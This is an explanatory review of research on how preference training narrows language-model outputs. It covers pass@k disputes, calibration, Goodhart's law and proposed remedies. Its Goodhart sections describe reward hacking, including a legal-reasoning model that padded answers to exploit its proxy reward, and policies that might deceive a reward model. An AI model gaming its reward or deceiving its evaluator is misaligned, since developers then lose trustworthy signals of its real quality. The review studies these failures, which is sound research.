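Losing diversity harms some uses of a language model, but the evidence doesn't show that it makes a model worse at handling new kinds of prompt. Researchers use "generalisation" for several abilities: responding well to prompts unlike those in training, solving a problem at least once in many attempts, and reflecting the range of views that people hold. A model can improve at one of these while getting worse at another.

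### Quality on unfamiliar prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran the central early test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model, they compared supervised fine-tuning alone, supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF, and best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model.

The comparison covered summarisation and instruction following. For summarisation, the researchers trained models on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and 64,000 comparisons, then tested them on other Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction following, they took models from AlpacaFarm, a research framework, and tested them on three sets of instructions. The first resembled the training data, the second, AlpacaEval, mixed instructions from other datasets, and the third was harder and contained requests with several steps.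 GPT-4 judged whether each answer beat a reference answer.

RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test set, familiar or not. All methods lost a similar amount of quality on the unfamiliar prompts from news articles and AlpacaEval, but the RLHF model lost much less than the others on the multi-step instructions.

Kirk and colleagues then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and meaning than the supervised model's, but its summaries of different posts were only slightly less varied. The RLHF model was the better one on news articles too. These results count against a simple link between diversity and generalisation, such as Shi and colleagues' suggestion that varied outputs help a model handle new prompts.

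Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between generalisation and diversity, but neither of their tasks showed both a clear gain in generalisation and a large loss of diversity. RLHF generalised clearly better on multi-step instructions, although initial tests found no meaningful difference in diversity between the instruction-following models. In summarisation, RLHF greatly reduced diversity, and its performance dropped at least as much on unfamiliar text as that of the other methods. Narrow outputs are therefore compatible with good performance on new prompts, but the experiment doesn't show that narrowness causes it. Best-of-16 sampling beat RLHF on the news articles, and its summaries of different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the supervised model's.

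Raising the KL penalty lowered both quality and per-input diversity, even though in the exact solution a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the more varied reference model.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, presented at a workshop of the European computational linguistics conference EACL. They trained the same LLaMA model on a mix of ordinary instructions and safety data, using four preference methods: DPO; PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual reinforcement learning step in RLHF); KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad; and ORPO, which adds a preference term to a supervised loss. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with at a temperature of 1.

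| Method | Requests like those in training | BeaverTails (unfamiliar) | DataAdvisor (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |

ORPO was the only one of the four preference methods whose outputs were no less varied in meaning than the supervised model's, and it was the weakest of the four on unfamiliar harmful requests. The supervised term in its loss may explain both results, since it keeps the model close to its starting point. The link is tentative, because an average of three diversity measures showed little difference between the methods. The supervised model's results make it look weaker than it is, because it was trained without safety data.

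Supervised fine-tuning can also generalise better than these comparisons suggest. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that it matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks when the training data included varied instructions and worked reasoning. This is evidence that varied training data helps generalisation, not that varied outputs do.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for varied outputs. It proves that when a problem has several correct solutions and some stop working as conditions change, spreading probability evenly over the correct solutions gives the best worst-case result. If one of three solutions stops working, a policy that used them evenly keeps two thirds of its success rate, while a policy that used one solution 98% of the time could keep only 2%. The argument assumes that the policy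 can't notice the change and switch solutions, which a language model may be able to do if the prompt describes the new conditions.

### Success within many attempts

When a program can check answers, a user can sample many and keep one that passes. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, then

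pass@k = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. Before training, the model solves an easy problem in 40% of attempts and a hard one in 2%. Training raises the success rate on easy problems to 80% and lowers it on hard ones to 0.1%.

| Attempts | Before: easy | Before: hard | Before: all | After: easy | After: hard | After: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
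| 1 | 40% | 2% | 21% | 80% | 0.1% | 40% |
| 10 | 99% | 18% | 59% | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 100% | 10% | 55% |

With one attempt, the trained model does almost twice as well as the original model. The original overtakes it at the fifth attempt, and with a hundred attempts the trained model solves far fewer problems than the original.

Pass@k measures diversity only indirectly, because it depends on the total probability of correct answers, however that probability is divided among them. A model that always gives the same correct solution to each problem has a perfect pass@k. Losing diversity lowers pass@k only when it leaves the model with almost no chance of solving some problems.

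Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proposes an explanation for how this happens. The model has a set of strategies that it uses across many problems. Suppose 70% of problems can be solved only with algebra and 30% only with geometry, and the right strategy always works. A model that picks each strategy half the time solves 50% of problems at the first attempt and 99.9% within ten. If training makes it pick algebra 95% of the time, first-attempt success rises to 68%, but success within ten attempts falls to 82%.

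Liu proves that when every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in first-attempt accuracy lowers success on at least one problem. The loss disappears if one strategy works at least as well as the others on every problem. The theorem also assumes that the model uses the same mix of strategies for every problem, so it leaves out the most useful thing training could teach, recognising when a problem needs a particular strategy, such as geometry.

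#### Evidence from preference training

Slocum and colleagues ran the most direct test with a preference signal. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO and with a variant that rewards entropy more strongly. They then drew 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH, a harder set of competition-style problems.

Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard ones, it led when the models had few attempts, but the more varied model overtook it with more attempts. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the more varied model was 10% ahead after 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84. Because the experiment changed the incentive for variety directly, it is better evidence of a causal effect than a comparison of unrelated models. It shows that more variety would have helped DPO on these problems, but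 it does not show whether the DPO model solved fewer of them than the model it was trained from.

#### The dispute over checkable rewards

A much larger literature on pass@k concerns reinforcement learning in which a program checks answers and rewards correct ones. Its results apply to preference training only by analogy, because the reward isn't based on preferences. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute by comparing trained models with their starting models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes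 a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but often reduces the range of problems it can solve.

Lower entropy explained only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to the base model, left first-attempt accuracy about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. The penalty also failed to preserve the starting model's abilities in the summarisation experiment by Kirk and colleagues.

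Some critics objected to the measure because a model given enough attempts may reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a mathematical solution only if its reasoning is also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at up to 1,024 attempts on two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 hard GSM8K problems that the base model solved. Guessing may therefore matter more on harder problems, such as those from AIME.

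*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline to training for too long on problems the model can already solve. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one is correct, the estimated chance of success is 1/8 per attempt, which makes at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) practically certain. Further updates on that problem can't raise pass@256, but they keep concentrating the policy on fewer answers. In the paper's run with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average first-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

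The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where none of the eight answers was correct, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The total number of solved problems can therefore fall even as the model gains new abilities, and rewarding correctness does not have to cause that fall.

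#### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) provides the strongest check on the published curves. Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve reuse the same samples, so a visible crossing can easily be noise. Yang required clear evidence that the trained model was ahead at some number of attempts and behind at a larger one. Of nine public models, one narrowly passed this test, and none passed after correcting for the nine tests.

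Limits on answer length distorted some comparisons. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit in 31% of attempts and its trained version in 12%. The two models' curves did not cross at that limit, but they did at 32,000 tokens.

Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 competition problems with the longer limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters began to fall behind their base model at somewhere between 11 and about 60 attempts per problem, while two with 7 billion showed no clear loss. The average effect on hard problems was positive. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of previously solvable problems on which the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer, which is a more serious fault than settling on one of several good answers. For example, the smaller base model had solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one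 of the two 1.5-billion-parameter models solved one problem 105 times but never solved the other.

Yang ran a controlled comparison of versions of a small mathematics model. The four trained with GRPO fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts per problem and were still behind at 4,096, while a version with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning on outside solutions raised pass@k while making the answers less diverse. A model can therefore learn to solve more problems even as its output diversity falls, if the training data contain methods that are new to it.

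Recent results are still mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's first-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) measured OLMo-2-1B at 13 checkpoints and found that GSM8K accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while first-attempt accuracy kept rising.

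The claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones is therefore too strong. Losses occur, but they are usually a few percentage points and depend on the model, the length of training and the choice of problems. Preference training could cause larger losses, because it also rewards some correct answers more than others for their style, and a small β magnifies those differences. There is little direct evidence either way apart from the DPO experiment by Slocum and colleagues.

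### Opinions, confidence and writing

Narrow outputs do the clearest damage when the user wants a distribution of answers. A researcher using a model to simulate survey respondents needs minority answers to appear in roughly the right proportions. The survey experiments in the previous section show that finished models often get these proportions wrong, but supervised fine-tuning may cause much of the mismatch.

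Concentration also makes a model's probabilities less useful as a sign of confidence. A model is well calibrated if the answers it assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Slocum and colleagues measured calibration on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about common misconceptions and one covering 57 academic subjects. DPO made calibration significantly worse than in the supervised model, and the variant with more entropy improved it at similar accuracy. A user who relies on the probabilities to decide which answers to check would trust the DPO model too often.

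In writing, the loss of diversity mainly harms the collection of texts rather than any single one. A story that opens with a lighthouse keeper may be good, and its author may never see the hundreds of others that open the same way. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a co-writing experiment by Padmakumar and He (2023), in which essays that people wrote with help from an RLHF-trained model were less diverse than those written with a base model. Both groups had a model's help, so the comparison bears directly on post-training.

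Other evidence on writing concerns AI use in general. Doshi and Hauser (2024), cited by Slocum and colleagues, found that generative AI made individual writers' work more creative but the work as a whole less diverse. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on Gwern.net, argues that this loss of diversity cripples creative writing, and that models even refuse to write unrhymed poetry. This is an informed opinion based on examples, and no experiment has yet measured how much readers or writers lose.

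### When narrower outputs are better

Variety has no value for many requests. Someone who asks for the boiling point of a liquid wants the same correct answer every time. Variety is dangerous when the request is harmful. By the pass@k formula, a model that complies in 2% of attempts has a 28% chance of complying at least once in 16 attempts. Some of the lost variety also consists only of mistakes, as Karouzos and colleagues found with failed programs.

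Shypula and colleagues therefore propose counting only variety among good outputs. They turned 108 competition problems into open-ended tasks by keeping the description of the input and removing the question, so that a model could write any program that accepts such input. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input and returned a result, and two programs counted as different if they gave different results on at least one input. They compared base, supervised and preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

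The preference-tuned models were less diverse than the supervised ones on an ordinary embedding measure, but more diverse when only valid programs were counted. This increase was large for models trained with reinforcement learning and not statistically significant for DPO alone.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that in 32 attempts each, a supervised model writes 10 valid programs, 9 of them distinct, and a preference-tuned model writes 24, 15 of them distinct. The preference-tuned model gives the user more distinct valid programs, although a larger share of its valid programs are repeats. Shypula and colleagues found this kind of repetition when they compared valid programs alone. Because it repeats itself more, the preference-tuned model might run out of new programs sooner over thousands of samples, which would shrink or reverse its advantage.

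They reached a similar conclusion for 100 creative-writing prompts, but the measure is less convincing. A language model scored each story's quality from 0 to 1 and rated how similar pairs of stories were. For each pair, the researchers multiplied together the two quality scores and the dissimilarity. If training raises both stories' quality from 0.5 to 0.8 and halves their dissimilarity from 0.6 to 0.3, the score still rises from 0.15 to 0.19. A reader who wants fresh ideas would not regard that as greater diversity, because the stories have become much more alike.

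### Which tasks suffer

The evidence of harm is strongest for simulated opinion surveys, calibration, and hard problems where a user can check many attempts. In each case, the user needs answers or probabilities that a concentrated policy underweights. The co-writing experiment adds evidence of harm to collections of essays, but it measured how similar the essays were, not whether anyone was worse off.

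Loss of diversity could plausibly harm brainstorming, fiction writing and the production of synthetic training data, depending on how many outputs the user needs. A preference-tuned model may well be the better choice for a handful of usable ideas, because more of its outputs are good, but repetition limits its usefulness when the user needs a very large set. Kirk and colleagues suggest supervised models for story generation and red-teaming (writing many different attacks to find weaknesses in another system), but they did not test either use.

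There is no good evidence that narrower outputs make a model worse at answering factual questions, refusing harmful requests, or following ordinary instructions that need one good answer. Preference-tuned models did better in most experiments on unfamiliar prompts.

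## Is the narrowing of outputs a case of Goodhart's law?

Narrowing is only sometimes a Goodhart failure. If a reward model scores an answer too highly, the policy may learn to give that answer over and over. But policies also narrow when every score is correct, and some of the variety that real models lose consists of bad answers. Whether narrowing under correct scores counts as a failure depends on what the scores were supposed to measure.

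### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The paper distinguishes four types, all of which can arise in preference training.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. Picking the highest-scoring of a hundred answers favours those whose scores are too high by chance, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, compares this to drafting basketball players by height alone. It considers this type the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount the score accordingly. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online essay, doubts that this type belongs under Goodhart's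 law, since any imperfect measure will have some error. The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, higher scores can go with lower quality among the top-scoring answers.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the policy to answers for which the earlier relationship between the proxy and true quality no longer holds. For example, a proxy may keep rewarding longer answers after extra length has stopped improving them. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their curves to this type.

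Causal Goodhart occurs when training changes a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Gao and colleagues suggest that informative answers may be both long and good, in which case padding would lengthen an answer without making it more informative. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from a legal-reasoning model whose proxy rewarded surface features of its answers. Training increased those features until the answers hit the token limit. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged 0.03.

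Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, such as a policy that deliberately writes answers to deceive the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiment were too weak to do this, but warned that their scaling laws might no longer hold once models became capable of it. The agent can also be a human rater. Raters paid per comparison have a reason to choose quickly, and a reward model trained on their choices will favour answers that look good at a glance.

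When outputs narrow even though the scores are correct, the case resembles another that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, in which a goal has several causes and the metric relates to only some of them. How useful ten suggestions are depends on how good each one is and how much they differ, but scoring each answer separately measures only how good it is.

### Correct scores that leave out variety

Suppose a cat's owner asks for a name ten times and likes Smoky and Ash equally. If both names earn the same reward, alternating between them scores no higher than always answering Smoky. No other set of rewards for single answers can make a varied policy score higher than every repetitive one, because the average for a mixture always lies between the averages for its parts. Collecting more comparisons of single answers can't capture the value of variety either, however careful the raters are.

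The proxy here is the per-answer score, which is accurate for each name but misses some of what matters about the set. Korbak and colleagues expect collapse even under a perfect reward, and add that reward hacking can make it worse.

Other narrowing only removes bad answers. In Olmo 3, for example, failed programs accounted for most of the variety lost in code. A reader's comment on the online essay *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* gives the extreme example of a choice between saving a life and committing murder, where the developer wants total collapse onto one option.

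Variety between answers can also become variety within each answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) observes that fine-tuned models write longer answers, which may present several views that a base model would have spread over several samples. A measure that compares samples would then show a loss of diversity, even though each user might see more views than before.

### Why almost any imperfect reward can mislead

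*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward. If the policy can be any probability distribution and the true reward distinguishes between policies, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and the other gives every policy the same value and so provides no training signal.

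A proxy can rank every answer correctly and still fail this test. For example, three answers might have true qualities of 3, 2 and 0 but proxy scores of 3, 1 and 0.

| Policy | Average true quality | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle answer | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Best and worst answer, half the time each | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Training on the proxy would favour the policy in the second row, which is worse. The proxy ranks the answers correctly but understates how good the middle one is, which matters once a policy can mix answers. If the policy had to give the same answer every time, this proxy would be safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that safe, informative proxies that differ from the true reward always exist when the policy has only finitely many options. In the general case, the problem remains even among policies that already score close to the maximum.

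They also ask how much a reward can leave out, using a robot that cleans a fixed set of rooms and an owner who values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. In this example, omitting details is safe as long as all of them together matter less than any detail the reward includes. By analogy, ignoring variety would be harmless if it mattered less than the smallest quality difference that the reward records, but variety probably matters more than that among near-equivalent cat names.

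The theorem limits what can be guaranteed, but it does not predict that training will lead to reward hacking. Its definition counts every pair of policies, including ones that training would never reach, and Skalse and colleagues note that developers have usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, under which reward hacking has occurred only if the optimised policy's true reward is lower than the base policy's. By this test, a model whose true reward has passed its peak but is still above the base policy's is over-optimised but has not hacked its reward.

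### Where real quality turns down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why real quality rises and then falls. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action. For a model with three possible answers, the points fill a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer, and the centre is the policy that gives all three equally often. A reward is a direction across the triangle, and the average reward measures how far the policy has moved in that direction.

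Suppose answers A, B and C have proxy rewards of 2, 1 and −3 and true rewards of 1, 2 and −3. C scores far below the others on both rewards, but A scores slightly higher than B on the proxy and slightly lower on the true reward. Starting from the centre of the triangle, where all three answers are equally likely, the steepest path up the proxy lowers the probability of C until it reaches zero at the triangle's edge. The path then has to turn, because no probability can fall below zero.

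| Stage | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| C eliminated | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 0.99 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

As long as there are bad answers to remove, the proxy and the true reward rise together. Once those answers are gone, the proxy can rise only if probability moves from B to A, which lowers the true reward.

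An accurate reward would have narrowed this policy just as much. Training on the true reward also eliminates C and then converges on always answering B, which gives a true reward of 2. In this example, maximising the average reward causes the narrowing, and the error in the proxy only determines which answer remains.

The same picture gives a rule for stopping. The angle between the two reward directions measures how much they disagree, and here it is about 22 degrees. If a developer knows that the angle is at most θ, training should stop when

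proxy gain per unit of distance < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's reward vector

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.39. The proxy gains 3.74 per unit of distance on the way to the edge but only 0.71 along the edge, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true reward peaks.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards in small artificial environments such as grid worlds. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it often stopped training too soon, and the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle, and if the developer sets the limit too low, the rule no longer guarantees that the fall will be prevented. For a language model, estimating how often the policy takes each action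 would take a lot of computation and give noisy results, so the rule is more useful as an explanation than as a tool.

### When the KL penalty gives no protection

Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy away from the reward model's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail completely if the errors make the reward heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of an extreme reward shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally,

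exp(s·x) · P(reward > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every s > 0

where P is the probability under the reference model. In that case, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

For example, suppose a fault in the reward model gives a few meaningless strings a reward of 1,000, while ordinary answers get around 0. A policy that outputs one of these strings once in a thousand answers raises its average reward by about 1. The other 999 answers are unchanged, so the divergence stays small. If the faulty reward were larger, the policy could get the same increase with even less divergence, because it would need to output the strings less often.

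In the table, the share of reference answers with a reward above t is 1/t³ for a heavy tail and exp(−t) for a light one. In both cases the policy gives such answers with frequency 1/t, which adds at least about 1 to the average reward.

| t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The penalty for an extra unit of reward shrinks towards zero with the heavy tail, whatever the value of β, but stays close to β with the light tail. Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed failure catastrophic because the policy can get an enormous reward without being any more useful than the reference model. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Capping the reward rules them out.

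The reward models they tested seem safer than this. They examined a small reward model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling, partly by scoring 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and added only about 0.02 to the average reward.

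Kwa and colleagues prove that real quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. Light tails alone do not guarantee this. Real quality fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so at least one condition must have failed, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent of quality. If a reward model is accurate on very good and very bad answers but noisy on mediocre ones, for example, the highest scores go to mediocre answers that it happens to overrate, even though the errors at each level of quality average out to zero.

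### Over-optimisation and narrowing can occur separately

If narrowing were simply a symptom of over-optimisation, the two would always appear together. Published experiments contain all four combinations.

| Quality | Variety | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Falls | A grid policy trained by Sinha and colleagues settled on one of four equally good regions |
| Falls | Rises | Some hinge-loss models trained by Shi and colleagues became more random and switched languages mid-answer |
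| Falls | Falls | Text generators in studies cited by Korbak and colleagues became less fluent and more repetitive |
| Holds | Rises | Models that GX-Chen and colleagues trained with a modified reward gave more varied answers of equal quality |

The grid experiment is the clearest evidence that narrowing can happen without a faulty reward. An exact formula set the reward for every position, so the reward had no errors for the policy to exploit. A grid is much simpler than language, but GX-Chen and colleagues saw the same narrowing in a language model that had to choose between the numbers 1 and 2.

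Korbak and colleagues cite studies of translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code. These studies are weaker evidence about what causes the narrowing, because imperfect rewards and reward maximisation itself may both have contributed.

The heavy-tailed policies that Kwa and colleagues describe would be an even clearer case of proxy failure without narrowing. Nearly all their answers would be the same as the reference model's, and a tiny share would be nonsense with an extremely high score.

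### A broken measure or a badly chosen objective?

Goodhart's law predicts that a score and the goal it stands for will rise together and then separate, and lost diversity arguably fits this pattern. Early in training, a higher average score means fewer bad answers. Once most answers are good, the score can rise further only if the model concentrates on the slightly better-scoring ones, which leaves users who wanted variety worse off. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that supports this reading, which shows that an agent optimising a limited evaluation signal must under-invest in the qualities the signal omits.

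GX-Chen and colleagues argue the opposite, that collapse naturally results from correctly optimising the objective. Training produced the high average score that the developers asked for, under the weak penalty they chose. Each score still means what it meant before training, so no measure has failed.

Much of this disagreement comes from whether each side compares single outputs or whole policies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says a reward is misspecified if it fails to preserve the true order of preference among outputs. By that standard, a reward that scores single answers correctly is not misspecified, however narrow the policy becomes. Skalse and colleagues compare whole policies. If we extend their definition to a goal that includes variety, the same reward is hackable, because it can favour a repetitive policy over a varied one that users would prefer.

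The developer's goal likewise matters when training raises first-attempt accuracy but lowers pass@k. This is the intended result if the developer wants one reliable answer, but it is over-optimisation of the wrong measure if they planned to sample a hundred answers and keep the best.

Researchers can't tell from ordinary training records alone which explanation applies to a particular model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that during mode collapse the reward improves, the KL divergence stabilises and each output still scores well.

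One way to test whether Goodhart's law explains the narrowing is to make the reward more accurate. In the setup used by Gao and colleagues, a developer could do this directly by training one policy on the proxy and another on the gold model that labelled the proxy's training data, with the same β and reward scale. If most of the narrowing disappears with the gold model, errors in the proxy caused it. If the narrowing remains, the objective or the training method is responsible.

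The formula for the exact solution predicts the odds between any two answers, so it can be used to separate the effects of the objective from those of the training method. Suppose the reference model favours Smoky over Ash by 2 to 1, Smoky's reward is 0.1 higher, and β is 0.1. The trained policy should then favour Smoky by about 5.4 to 1. If the measured odds are close to that, training solved the objective as written, but if they are 100 to 1, training went well past the objective's solution.

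Such overshooting occurred in the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes one possible mechanism. Suppose "wedding" earns a reward of 1 and "party" earns 0.5. Every time the model writes "party", its estimate of the expected reward drops, so the next "wedding" again earns more than expected and becomes more probable. A commenter blamed the fixed learning rate and poor exploration instead. The theory's proponent later wrote that the evidence had made him think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models.

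Neither test shows whether the narrowing leaves anyone worse off. To find out, researchers could ask people to compare sets of ten answers to the same prompt, one set from before the narrowing and one from after, instead of single answers. If people prefer the earlier, more varied set even though its answers score lower individually, the per-answer score no longer tracks what they want. If they prefer the later set, the narrowing has done them little or no harm.

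The experiments with exact rewards show that narrowing can happen without errors in the reward, but they don't show how much those errors add in a large chat model. Goodhart's law in preference training also can't explain the diversity a model lost earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, when there was no preference score to optimise. In the Think version of Olmo 3, nearly all of the loss happened at that earlier stage.

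## What reduces the narrowing, and at what cost?

Developers can reduce the narrowing by changing the training objective, the examples or rewards used in training, or how they prompt the finished model. Most of these remedies lower the quality of a typical answer, and some vary the wording of answers more than their meaning. Ensembles of reward models and stricter penalties delay over-optimisation but do little to restore variety.

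### Changing the target

Narrow outputs are often the exact solution of the usual objective, so several groups have rewritten the objective. The table shows what four proposals would produce in the cat-name example, where the rewards are 1 for Smoky, 0.5 for Ash and Misty, and 0 for Pebble. β is 0.5 for the methods that use it.

| Target | Smoky | Ash | Misty | Pebble | Effective number of names | Average reward |
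|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual objective | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| Preference matching | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Separate weights, α = 1 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 3.4 | 0.69 |
| MARA, threshold 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 2.8 | 0.75 |

#### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues want the policy to give each answer as often as raters' preferences imply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means making π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)). Smoky is then 2.7 times as likely as Pebble, which matches Smoky winning 73% of their comparisons. They worked backwards from this goal and found that the objective must add −log π(y) to the reward. The average of this term over the policy's answers is the policy's entropy, so training maximises average reward plus entropy.

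This objective has no reference model, so meaningless strings can take a large share of the probability even if each one scores badly, because they vastly outnumber sensible answers. The practical version therefore adds the entropy term only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and applies the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere.

Xiao and colleagues tested preference matching by measuring the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for pairs of answers and the reward model's preferences. For Llama-2-7B with β = 1, the divergence was 2.23 after standard RLHF and 1.57 with preference matching. The average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's own tokens are, rose from 4.82 to 5.64.

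The measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method rewards entropy. These figures appear to be averages per token. Multiplying them by the answer lengths gives totals of about 113 and 201, so the entropy of whole answers went up. A policy can increase its entropy bonus by writing longer answers, since every extra token adds some uncertainty. The policy's odds moved closer to the reward model's preferences in this experiment, but that doesn't show that a user who asked the same question ten times would get more varied answers.

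#### Separate weights for variety and closeness

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into its two parts. The policy maximises

average of r(y) + α · H(π) + β · Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

where α sets the reward for variety and β the pull towards the reference model. With α = β, this is the usual objective. The best policy is proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

which is the usual best policy raised to the power β/α. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole answers. Developers can train this way without a reward model by using α for the policy's log-probabilities in the DPO loss and β for the reference model's.

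Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, which can change the ranking of whole answers. Suppose a model has two equally likely openings. After one of them, a single ending has probability 0.7 and ten others have 0.03 each. After the other, two endings have 0.5 each. The most probable whole answer has probability 0.35, and the next two have 0.25 each. An ordinary temperature of 2 lowers the first to 0.16 and leaves the other two at 0.25, which reverses the order. Applying a temperature of 2 to the probabilities of whole answers instead gives 0.21 for the first and 0.18 for each of the other two, which preserves the order.

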